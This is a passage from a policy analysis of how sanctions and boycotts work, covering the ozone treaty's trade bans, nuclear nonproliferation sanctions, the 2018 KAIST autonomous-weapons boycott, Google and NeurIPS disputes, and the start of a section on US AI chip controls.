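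Membership then grew quickly. Bangladesh joined in August 1990 and Argentina in September, according to LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*. By 1997 the treaty had 163 members. The 24 countries still outside had about 120 million people in total and did not produce or consume significant amounts of the chemicals. When Timor-Leste ratified the treaty in September 2009, it had 196 members and became the first environmental treaty with universal membership, the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2009) reported.

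### How much credit the trade bans deserve

Duncan Brack, who published a book on the treaty's trade provisions in 1996, concluded that these provisions helped significantly to attract members. The OECD agrees that they mattered but considers it impossible to separate their effect from that of the Fund's money. It argues that the Fund brought in China and India, after which almost every other country was better off as a member. This fits both the order of events and the invented example, in which aid lowers the number of members needed before joining is worthwhile.

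The early cuts in CFC use had other causes. The OECD's figures for consumption of CFCs and halons, in thousands of tonnes weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone, show where those cuts took place:

| | 1986 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 364 | about 0 |
| European Community | 343 | 40 |
| Japan | 135 | 20 |
| Russia | 129 | 33 (1993) |
| China | 47 | 91 |
| South Korea | 12 | 13 |
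| India | 2 | 7 |

The largest reductions were in rich countries that had negotiated the treaty. The trade bans penalised only countries outside it, so fear of them cannot be the main reason these rich countries complied, though the bans did protect their industries from losing production to non-members. CFC consumption nearly doubled in China and tripled in India, which the treaty allowed because developing countries did not have to freeze their use until 1999.

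Substitutes made the cuts much easier than industry had predicted. In October 1986 DuPont, the main American producer of CFCs, announced that it could bring alternatives to market in volume within five years if it had the right incentives. A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and Barrett points out that they were also the companies best placed to make the replacements. The treaty therefore gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. Many users found they needed no replacement chemical. Texas Instruments saved more than $300,000 a year by redesigning its production so that its circuit boards needed less cleaning.

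Governments also had good reason to comply even without a penalty, because the benefits were large and widely shared. Dutch and American researchers cited by the OECD estimated that without limits, skin cancer rates would quadruple by 2100. With the limits as amended in 1992, they expected a peak increase of about 10% around 2060.

The trade bans probably did most to bring countries with large export industries, such as South Korea, into the protocol and to stop companies from moving production abroad. The OECD found very few documented cases of such moves. The bans alone were not enough to bring in China and India. Without those two countries, growth in the developing world could have cancelled out much of what the rich countries achieved.

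### Cheating by members

Article 4 gave members no comparable penalty to use against one another. They relied mostly on questions, publicity and money. Victor reports that they once threatened to withdraw Multilateral Fund money from Mauritania, which had not reported its data, and that the threat worked almost immediately.

Russia was harder to deal with because it was a large producer. According to Barrett, other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and the hint worked. Any effect was slow, because Russia was breaking the limits in 1996 and the OECD expected it to break them again in 1997, though Russia had begun to restrict its exports. Russia also received international aid for the phase-out, on condition that the treaty's committee approved its plans.

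Smugglers exploited the different deadlines for rich and poor countries. They could disguise new CFCs as recycled ones, which members could still trade legally, and sell them to owners of old air conditioners and refrigerators. A 1997 estimate put illegal trade at 20,000 tonnes a year. Governments responded by requiring licences for imports and exports, but they rejected a proposal to ban trade with members that failed to set up a licensing system.

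The most serious known breach came after 2010, by which time members had reported ending CFC production worldwide. Atmospheric concentrations of CFC-11, used mainly in insulating foam, should then have fallen faster, but their decline slowed. In 2018 scientists announced that someone was probably making it again. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced at least 40% to 60% of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, chiefly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They used air measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan and computer models of how wind carried the pollution.

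NOAA (2021), the US agency that runs one of the two global monitoring networks, gives these later estimates of CFC-11 emissions, in thousands of tonnes a year:

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (world figure to 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

The global ranges overlap, but scientists can estimate the changes more precisely than the totals. They put the rise at 13,000 tonnes a year and the later fall at 17,000, each give or take 7,000.

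In 2018 campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 among Chinese foam makers. According to *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* in HVAC&R News, China's environment ministry disputed the scientists' findings in 2019 but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties. This did not require a trade ban, and Article 4 would not have applied because China was a member of the protocol.

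The scientists' announcement may not explain the whole correction, because some of the fall in emissions may have begun before it. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Western and colleagues, 2021) found that emissions of related chemicals fell one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was declining during 2017 and 2018. Detection was also slow, since emissions had been rising for about five years before anyone published the evidence. Gaps in monitoring have left part of the global increase unexplained, and the foam made in those years will keep leaking CFC-11.

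### What made the limit enforceable

The following questions test whether another limit has the features that helped here:

- Would the sender benefit from the trade ban even if the target never gave in? CFC importers were taking business from members' own factories, so members had reason to carry out the threat.
- Do the countries imposing the ban control markets or supplies that the target cannot replace? A few small members could not have put much pressure on South Korea.
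- Can a customs officer recognise the restricted product? CFCs in a refrigerator are easy to find, but CFCs once used to clean a circuit board are not.
- Can the target give up the technology at a modest cost, and can the companies that lose the old business earn money from its replacement?
- Does compliance end the penalty promptly, and will someone help targets that cannot afford to comply?
- Can outsiders detect a breach without the target's cooperation, and soon enough to reverse the damage? Stations in neighbouring countries could measure CFC-11 in the air without entering a Chinese factory.

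## Sanctions against nuclear weapons programmes

Governments have used sanctions against nuclear weapons programmes for half a century. Stopping these programmes is harder than phasing out CFCs, because nuclear weapons have no substitute and a government that wants them usually thinks its safety depends on them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many more could have built them. The United States has pressured both allies and enemies, and the allies have been much more likely to give in.

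### The rules and the penalties

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. It lets five members keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire them and must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which puts their number at 186. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

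The treaty sets no penalty for cheating. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The Safeguards System of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2021), the IAEA's board can report a violation to the UN Security Council. The council can then order every UN member to impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members, the same five countries that the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons, can veto the order.

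In 1971 a group of nuclear exporters, the Zangger Committee, began listing goods that they would sell to countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only under IAEA inspection. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven suppliers met in London in response, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which they formed, covers more technologies than the Zangger Committee and applies its restrictions to all countries, not only those outside the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*.

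The US Congress also responded to India's test with the Symington amendment of 1976 and the Glenn amendment of 1977, which cut off aid to countries that trade in enrichment or reprocessing technology. Both technologies can produce bomb material. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. The Glenn amendment also penalises nuclear tests. Under the current text in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, a country that imports enrichment equipment loses economic and military aid unless it opens all its nuclear facilities to the IAEA. A third law, the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 95-242* (1978), set conditions for exporting American nuclear material and equipment.

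These laws made punishment the default, so the threat became more credible. A president could still waive the enrichment penalty by certifying in writing that imposing it would seriously harm vital US interests and that the country had given reliable assurances it would not build a bomb.

Waivers weakened US sanctions against Pakistan's nuclear programme. President Jimmy Carter found Pakistan in violation in 1979 because it was secretly building an enrichment plant. The Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help to oppose the invasion. *Confrontation and Retreat* (Hathaway, 2000) records that aid continued from 1982 to 1990 only through waivers. In October 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, President George H. W. Bush could no longer certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Most aid stopped, but the threat of losing it had come too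 late to stop the weapons programme.

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and both kept their weapons despite the sanctions President Bill Clinton imposed on each within days. American farmers stood to lose wheat sales to Pakistan, so Congress exempted farm credits within two months. It then let the president waive most of the other sanctions for a year, and in 1999 it let him waive them indefinitely.

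### Who never started

Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only Iran and Iraq did so in the years that followed, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of the political scientist. (Syria later built a secret reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007.) In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) credits the American laws with much of this decline.

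He argues that the selection effect applies to nuclear weapons, because governments that depend on the United States never start a programme and those that do start one mostly have little to lose from sanctions.

Miller tested this in three ways. He used data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 to examine whether those that relied more on the United States for trade, aid or troops were less likely to pursue a weapon once the laws were in force. He compiled a list of US nonproliferation sanctions to see how often they stopped a programme already under way. He also studied the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes in detail. He found that dependent countries had been less likely to pursue weapons since the late 1970s, but that sanctions on existing programmes mostly failed. In the later book version of the study, sanctions on existing programmes succeeded in three of 22 cases (14%).

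Under the theory, imposed sanctions can still work if the target did not expect them or if they hurt more than it expected. South Korea and Taiwan did not expect them, since both began their programmes before the laws existed. Iran and Iraq faced sanctions from many countries at once, which hurt more than they had expected.

*Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) mostly accepts that the threat of sanctions deterred some countries, but questions how much it contributed. The sanctions laws arrived within a few years of the NPT and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so Matthew Fuhrmann and Julia Macdonald doubt that anyone can cleanly separate their effects. Macdonald adds that Miller infers what governments believed mainly from what they did, though a government might believe a threat and carry on anyway because it thinks it can hide the programme. Jayita Sarkar notes that Washington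 often ignored nuclear weapons programmes, as it did with Pakistan's.

Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the NPT was in force but the American laws were not. He also asks why supplier controls would stop only America's friends, when they applied to everyone. He concedes that he would have liked more internal documents from the target governments.

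His replies are fairly convincing about supplier controls but less so about American protection. Dependent countries also tended to have that protection, and it gave them less need for a bomb. Protection alone cannot explain the pattern, because South Korea and Taiwan had it when they started their programmes, though both had begun to doubt that it would last.

### South Korea and Taiwan

In 1971 the United States withdrew about 20,000 of its troops from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee feared that the rest would follow and started a secret weapons programme. Its most important item was a reprocessing plant that South Korea had agreed to buy from France.

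American officials demanded that Park cancel the purchase. They threatened to withhold financing for a nuclear power station and warned that the whole security relationship was at risk, while Canada held up the sale of a reactor. Park cancelled the French plant in January 1976, five months before Congress passed the Symington amendment, so the sanctions laws cannot explain his decision. South Korea's dependence on the United States, which Miller emphasises, can explain it, because the country could not replace American troops, weapons and loans.

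South Korea never built a nuclear weapon. In 2004 it admitted that its scientists had secretly separated plutonium in 1982 and enriched uranium in 2000, both in amounts far too small for a bomb.

Taiwan started its programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964. It bought a research reactor from Canada that was well suited to making plutonium, and its scientists worked on ways to extract the plutonium. In 1976 and 1977 the United States demanded that Taiwan stop, and threatened to end nuclear cooperation. Taiwan dismantled its reprocessing equipment, but in 1987 it secretly began building a new plutonium extraction facility. Chang Hsien-yi, a senior scientist in the programme who was working for the CIA, fled to the United States in January 1988 with the evidence. The United States made Taiwan close the reactor, and the programme ended.

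Taiwan was especially exposed to sanctions because it got about half its electricity from nuclear power in the mid-1980s and bought the fuel from the United States. Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that civilian nuclear programmes make countries more vulnerable to sanctions in this way and also attract monitoring, so countries with nuclear power are no more likely than others to seek weapons.

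In both cases the United States got what it wanted without giving up much, and ordinary people hardly noticed. But Taiwan's first concession did not last, and only an informer exposed its second attempt to develop nuclear weapons.

### Libya

Muammar Gaddafi sought nuclear weapons from the early 1970s and renounced them in December 2003. In between, Libya was under some of the broadest sanctions of the period, though mostly for reasons other than its nuclear programme. The United States banned nearly all trade with Libya in 1986 over terrorism. Starting in 1992, the UN Security Council restricted flights, arms and some oil equipment to make Libya hand over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. It suspended those sanctions in 1999, when Gaddafi handed over the suspects.

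The nuclear programme grew during this period. Libya revived it in 1995 and bought equipment from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, including parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. It also obtained a bomb design. Sanctions and the export controls made good equipment and foreign expertise harder to get, but sanctions had not made Gaddafi stop. Libya never produced a useful quantity of enriched uranium.

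Gaddafi's reversal had several possible causes. Libyan officials opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, just before those countries invaded Iraq over its supposed weapons. In October, Western governments seized a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which showed how much they knew. But a US official who took part in earlier talks has written that Libyan envoys offered to discuss their weapons programmes in 1999, four years before the invasion. Libya's oil industry needed American technology and investment, and the United States had made clear it would keep its own sanctions until the weapons were gone.

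Jacob (2023), a dissertation on Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran, argues that sanctions can work by limiting a nuclear programme's resources or by changing a government's motives, and that they have at times been an intermediate step towards ending a programme. Libya fits this account. Sanctions slowed its work and gave Gaddafi something to gain by stopping, though fear of an attack probably affected when he stopped. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004.

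### Iran

Iran hid an enrichment plant from inspectors until opponents of the government exposed it in 2002. In 2007 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had stopped designing a weapon in 2003, before any UN sanctions. But it kept enriching uranium, saying it wanted fuel for power stations. The Security Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, imposed sanctions in December 2006, and tightened them several times up to 2010.

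Those sanctions mostly covered nuclear and military goods, and the programme expanded. The pressure became much heavier in 2012, when the European Union banned Iranian oil and the United States threatened to penalise foreign banks that handled payments for it. Oil exports fell by more than half, and Iran's economy shrank by around 7% that year.

Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to 3–5%, while weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. The oil figures below are approximate because Iran disguises many of its shipments.

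| | Oil exports, million barrels a day | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| 2011, before the oil sanctions | 2.5 | Up to 20%; about 8,000 centrifuges installed |
| 2013, under the oil sanctions | 1.1 | Up to 20%; about 19,000 installed |
| 2017, under the nuclear deal | Over 2 | Up to 3.67%; about 5,000 in use |
| 2020, after the US exit | 0.5 | Up to 4.5%; stockpile about eight times the deal's limit |
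| 2024 to mid-2025 | 1.5 | Up to 60%; about 441 kg at that level by June 2025 |

In 2013 Iran elected a new president, Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get the sanctions lifted. In the deal of July 2015, Iran accepted closer inspections and strict limits on its uranium stockpile, enrichment level and centrifuges. These increased the time it would have needed to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The other side also compromised by allowing Iran to continue enriching uranium, which the Security Council had demanded it stop. In his reply to Saunders and colleagues, Miller accepts that inducements were important in this case.

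Sanctions therefore seem to have helped produce a real but partial concession, after the programme had grown for six years under them. Iran is also the clearest case of coercion in which the sender continued its pressure after the target complied. President Donald Trump left the deal in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. His administration demanded that Iran end all enrichment and change its missile programme and regional policy.

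European governments opposed the move and forbade their companies to obey the new American sanctions. The companies obeyed anyway, because they could not risk losing access to the US market. The French oil company Total gave up a gas project worth nearly $5 billion. Iran's oil exports fell further than they had before the deal, yet Iran offered no comparable concession. It stayed within the deal's limits for about a year, then exceeded them step by step, and began enriching to 60% in April 2021. Exports later recovered as Chinese refiners bought the oil at a discount.

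The sanctions on Iran after 2018 did more economic damage than those before 2015 but did not work better. They came with larger demands, had fewer partners and gave Iran little reason to think that complying would bring lasting relief. *Sanctions for Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*, a book review from the Arms Control Association, reports that the sanctions scholar George Lopez considers the idea that defiance should lead to more sanctions one of policymakers' outdated assumptions.

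In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants. In September Britain, France and Germany restored the UN sanctions, using a clause in the 2015 deal that prevented any permanent member of the Security Council from vetoing their return. Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions. A new war began on 28 February 2026, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that this war also included strikes on nuclear facilities.

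Nobody outside Iran now knows how much of the programme remains. On 19 November 2026, Western governments pressed Iran to let inspectors return to the sites bombed in 2025, which it had still not done (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran has also never let the IAEA see an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026).

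Bombing did more physical damage to Iran's nuclear programme than sanctions had, but it led to the loss of the inspections that would show whether Iran was rebuilding. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) recommends comparing such measures by both their chance of success and the dangerous reactions they may provoke. By that standard, the 2015 deal, at least while it lasted, looks better than what replaced it.

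### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but by the early 1990s inspectors suspected that it had hidden some of its plutonium. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil, two power reactors and better relations. The freeze lasted until the deal collapsed in 2002. Miller argues in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (CNAS, 2019) that the United States repeatedly delayed the promised benefits, including sanctions relief, and that North Korea started a secret enrichment programme only after these delays. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first weapon in October 2006.

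The Security Council imposed sanctions within days and tightened them after later tests. In 2016 and 2017 it banned most of North Korea's main exports, including coal, textiles and seafood, and limited its fuel imports. China, which accounts for over 90% of North Korea's trade, enforced these measures fairly strictly for a time, and North Korean exports fell by almost 90% in 2018.

Kim Jong Un stopped testing nuclear devices and long-range missiles and met Trump three times. In Hanoi in 2019 he offered to close North Korea's main nuclear complex if the United States supported lifting the most damaging sanctions. Trump wanted more, and the talks failed. Sanctions may have led Kim to negotiate, but shortly before the pause he had tested what he said was a hydrogen bomb and a missile that could reach the United States, so he had less need for further tests.

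North Korea's programme did not stop, and it is hard to show that sanctions slowed it much. By 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the country had about 50 warheads. North Korea smuggles coal and fuel, and its hackers steal cryptocurrency. China worries more about North Korea collapsing than about its weapons. Russia, which has bought North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, used its veto in 2024 to disband the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions.

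### Harm to civilians

Iraq is the best-known case of harm from sanctions. The Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and kept the ban after the war to make it disarm. Incomes collapsed. The most famous estimate of the harm came from a survey UNICEF published in 1999, which suggested that about 500,000 more young children had died than if earlier trends had continued. In *Changing Views on Child Mortality and Economic Sanctions in Iraq* (2017), Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli noted that surveys taken after Saddam Hussein's fall showed no such rise in child deaths, and concluded that his government had manipulated the data.

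Sanctions on Iran exempted food and medicine, but many banks refused to handle the payments for fear of American penalties. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that patients with epilepsy, cancer and rare diseases had trouble getting drugs as a result. For North Korea, researchers working with the campaign Korea Peace Now estimated that delays and funding shortfalls caused by sanctions led to nearly 4,000 deaths in 2018, mostly of young children. They modelled the effects of interrupted aid because nobody could count the deaths. North Korea's government also chose to spend scarce money on weapons.

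In a broader study in *The Lancet Global Health* (2025), Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot compared death rates in 152 countries between 1971 and 2021. They attributed about 564,000 deaths a year to sanctions imposed without UN authority, and found no clear effect from UN sanctions. Governments tend to sanction countries that are already in trouble, and statistical controls may not correct for this. The total is therefore uncertain, though even a much smaller number of deaths would be a serious harm.

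The harm from sanctions falls mostly on people whose governments are least likely to give in. South Koreans and Taiwanese lost almost nothing because their governments gave in early, while North Koreans have suffered for years and their government has kept its weapons.

### When a government can live without the weapon

South Korea had a powerful enemy and good reason to want a bomb, but it could live without one because American troops stayed. The United States could threaten something South Korea valued more than a bomb, and offer it safety if it gave up on the bomb. North Korea has no such protector against the United States, and Kim seems to think his weapons keep him and his government alive. The gain from defiance, G in the comparison p × L > G, is then so large that no plausible loss of trade exceeds it. Iran was in between for many years. It wanted the ability to build a weapon but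 had not decided to build one, and it traded part of that ability for oil sales.

A sender can push a government from one group towards the other. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after 1991, yet the sanctions continued and the United States invaded in 2003. NATO's air campaign helped to overthrow Gaddafi eight years after he disarmed, and North Korea's foreign ministry called his disarmament a trick that had left Libya open to attack. Miller warned in a CNAS essay that such episodes, along with the US exit from the Iran deal, make future threats less effective.

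The same distinction would apply to a country under pressure to stop training frontier AI models. Its leaders might give in if they see AI mainly as an industry. They probably would not if they expect a rival to use superintelligence to dominate them, especially when the country imposing the sanctions is still training such models itself.

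## The 2018 researchers' boycott of a Korean university over autonomous weapons

In April 2018, 56 AI and robotics researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean science and technology university. They believed it was helping to build autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They called off the boycott five days later, after the university's president promised that KAIST would not develop such weapons without meaningful human control. Few sanctions or boycotts have ended so quickly or required so little of the people imposing them. But KAIST said it had never planned to build these weapons, so the promise may not have changed what it did.

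### The research centre

On 20 February 2018 KAIST opened a joint research centre with Hanwha Systems, the defence electronics arm of the Hanwha conglomerate. Jun (2018), in *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons*, reported that 25 KAIST researchers would take part. The centre was to develop a command system, navigation software for an unmanned submarine, an aviation training system and a technique for tracking objects. Hanwha hoped to finish them by the end of the year.

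Jun wrote that the partners were "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms". Jun also explained that AI arms would find and destroy targets without human control, and gave armed quadcopters as an example. This explanation was about AI weapons in general, not the centre, but the boycott's organisers later said the centre had reportedly been developing weapons of this kind.

The researchers' suspicion was still reasonable. *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* (Park, 2018) reports that the partners themselves had announced in a press release that they were entering the competition for autonomous arms. Hanwha Systems' chief executive had also spoken of combining AI with existing weapons systems.

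### What the researchers demanded

Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, had been campaigning against autonomous weapons since 2015. According to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* (2018), he spent about a month asking KAIST what the centre would do and got no answer until he was about to announce a boycott.

He and his co-signatories published the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018) on 4 April. They worked in 30 countries and territories outside South Korea. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook.

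The researchers said they would boycott "all collaborations with any part of KAIST" until its president gave assurances that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". They would not visit KAIST, host its staff or contribute to any research project that involved it. The boycott therefore affected all of KAIST's researchers, including the many who had nothing to do with the centre.

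The signatories did not define meaningful human control. Walsh himself thought a machine should not decide who lives and dies, though he was happy for robots to clear minefields. KAIST could meet the demand and still keep the centre, its partnership with Hanwha and most kinds of military research.

### Five days in April

TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no* reported that KAIST responded within hours. Its president, Sung-Chul Shin, said he was saddened by the boycott and that KAIST had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons. He also promised that it would not research "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control", repeating the letter's wording. He said the centre would work on logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training. He did not mention object tracking, the task on Hanwha's list closest to aiming a weapon.

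The next day KAIST said it would continue to work with Hanwha and would not stop its other defence research. Park noticed that the university had removed the news of the centre's opening from its website and started describing Hanwha Systems as an "IT firm".

Walsh said that KAIST had left some questions unanswered and that he had been told all four of the centre's projects were autonomous weapons. IFLScience's *AI Researchers Sign Open Letter Calling For Boycott Of South Korean University* reported that he considered the reply a success but doubted that anyone could keep meaningful control of an autonomous submarine underwater.

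Walsh consulted the other signatories, and they ended the boycott on 9 April. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reproduces the closing statement, which praises KAIST's "swift and clear commitment". A United Nations group began a meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva the same day. Walsh had hoped the boycott would add urgency to those talks, so the publicity had already served one of its purposes.

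### What KAIST gave up

If KAIST was telling the truth about its plans, it gave up nothing. Its gain from defiance (G in the comparison p × L > G) was then close to zero, so even a small threat would have been sufficient. If it did plan to develop autonomous weapons, it made a real concession. The public evidence is not enough to tell which was the case.

The boycott produced a public commitment from the president, a modest gain for Walsh after a month of private questions had failed to get one. Colleagues, journalists and students could later hold the president to it.

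The signatories accepted the university's promise without asking for an inspection, and there appears to be no published outside assessment of the centre's work. An inspection might not have shown whether the work was meant for autonomous weapons, because the same navigation or tracking software can be used in weapons with or without human control. Hanwha Systems made no promise and could have adapted the centre's software elsewhere.

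Relations between the two sides improved quickly. KAIST set up a subcommittee on AI ethics, according to Jun's *KAIST launches ethics subcommittee on AI* (2018), and invited Walsh to speak. *KAIST workshop on Taming AI* (UnBias, 2018) reports that he spoke on 21 June at a public forum, where Korean journalists were still following up on the boycott.

KAIST's military research grew. KAIST's *History of Institute for Security Convergence* lists a series of agreements with the armed forces, including one signed six weeks after the boycott ended. Lee's *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration* and Asia Economy's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology* describe new projects with Hanwha companies.

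| Date | KAIST's partner or project | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | South Korean navy | Cooperation agreement |
| March 2019 | South Korean army | AI cooperation centre |
| 2019 | Future Defense AI Research Center | Seven-year programme on core defence technologies |
| August 2020 | Hanwha Systems | AI research and training with KAIST's graduate school of AI |
| February 2021 | New laboratory at KAIST | Swarms of unmanned vehicles |
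| July 2023 | Hanwha Aerospace | Self-driving military vehicles for rough terrain |

None of this shows that KAIST broke its promise, because a vehicle that drives itself across a field does not necessarily choose its own targets. But the boycott did not stop KAIST from working on military AI or with Hanwha, and the signatories had not asked it to stop.

### Why it was so quick

Walsh needed to persuade only a few dozen people, many of whom already knew one another's work and had signed his earlier letters, whereas a consumer boycott has to reach millions of strangers. The signatories also gave up very little, since most of them could find other people to work with.

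KAIST could not easily replace the researchers who joined the boycott. A research university depends on foreign academics to write papers with its staff, invite them to conferences and take on its graduates. Their opinion also affects its ranking. The open letter mentions that KAIST was 46th in the QS World University Rankings, and at the time 40% of a university's QS score came from a survey of academics. A small group of the field's best-known people could therefore do more damage than a much larger group of people outside it.

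An arms maker like Hanwha is harder to pressure than a university because it sells mainly to governments and can find other shareholders. Norway excluded Hanwha from its state pension fund in 2008 over cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, but Hanwha's parent company was still making them ten years later.

The narrow demand also helped, because Shin could meet it with one sentence, on his own authority, without cancelling a contract or admitting wrongdoing. If the signatories had told KAIST to close the centre, he would have had to break with a major company and perhaps upset the South Korean military, and a week of bad publicity would probably not have been enough to make him do it.

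Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, describes the boycott as part of a series of successful campaigns by AI researchers and staff. He credits their success to a shared culture and to a shortage of skilled people, which gives them bargaining power over employers. Bargaining power only loosely explains the KAIST boycott, because the signatories did not work there and could not withhold their labour. Belfield also warns that both advantages could fade as universities train more specialists and the field outgrows the small conferences where everyone used to meet.

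### Google's staff and the Pentagon

Google's staff have tried to win a more expensive concession. They first tried in the same month as the KAIST boycott, when about 3,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew its Maven contract and published AI principles that included a pledge not to build weapons. It removed that pledge in February 2025.

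On 1 May 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) named Google among eight companies that had agreed to provide AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had tried to stop the deal from inside. His *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes lobbying senior people, including the chief scientist Jeff Dean, and proposing a framework that nobody evaluated. Another employee, the research engineer Sofia Liguori, resigned in October over the company's military contracts, according to Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026).

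Some of the remaining staff have turned to unions. On 12 November two British unions asked a government arbitration body to arrange a ballot at DeepMind, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). A company spokesman said Google had listened to staff on both sides and acted in good faith. The organisers want a right to refuse, on ethical grounds, projects such as technology that lets armies automate killing. The vote had not yet taken place when Steinhorn (2026) wrote *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* on 1 December.

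So far Google has kept the agreement. Seven other companies have signed up, so pulling out would lose Google business to competitors and anger a government whose goodwill it needs. Shin faced neither problem. People who resign one at a time are easier to replace than people who act together, which is an argument for the union. But even if the union wins a right to refuse work, Google could give that work to someone else.

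### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

Researchers won another quick concession in March 2026, this time by opposing a restriction. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, is run by a California foundation that must obey US sanctions law. On 23 March its organisers published a handbook that linked to a US government search tool covering many more organisations than the law required them to exclude. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported that this effectively shut out Chinese companies such as Huawei and SenseTime.

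Some researchers refused to review papers. One of them, Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore, had no connection to any institution on the list but thought the policy absurd, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology announced that it would stop paying for its members to attend the conference and stop counting papers accepted there as representative achievements in applications for its own funding (*Statement*, 2026).

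The organisers reversed the policy later that day, Baptista reported for Reuters. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and said it had never intended a wider ban. Like KAIST, NeurIPS could give in easily because it said it had not wanted what its critics objected to, and it is hard to know how much the pressure contributed. NeurIPS also depended heavily on the people threatening to leave. By 2025 China had overtaken the United States in papers presented at the conference, and Tsinghua University in Beijing had replaced Google as the largest contributor.

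The researchers could not change the law, so NeurIPS still has to exclude people and organisations on the US Treasury's main sanctions list.

The NeurIPS dispute also lasted longer than the one in South Korea. Walsh's group lifted its boycott within days of Shin's assurance, but weeks after the NeurIPS apology the Chinese association was still refusing to count the conference's papers. A former area chair of the conference told The Wire China that some Chinese researchers had decided not to submit work in case it hurt their careers. He said that the association and other national bodies had begun asking the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those conferences more competitive.

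## US chip controls on Chinese AI developers, 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most powerful AI chips away from Chinese developers. No government has done more to cut AI developers off from something they need. Chinese laboratories now have much less compute than their American rivals, though their best models are only some months behind. The US government wants to stay ahead of China. Unlike the sanctions on Iran or the boycott of KAIST, the chip controls are not tied to any demand, and the US has not offered to lift them in return for a promise to build AI more slowly or more safely.

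### How the controls work

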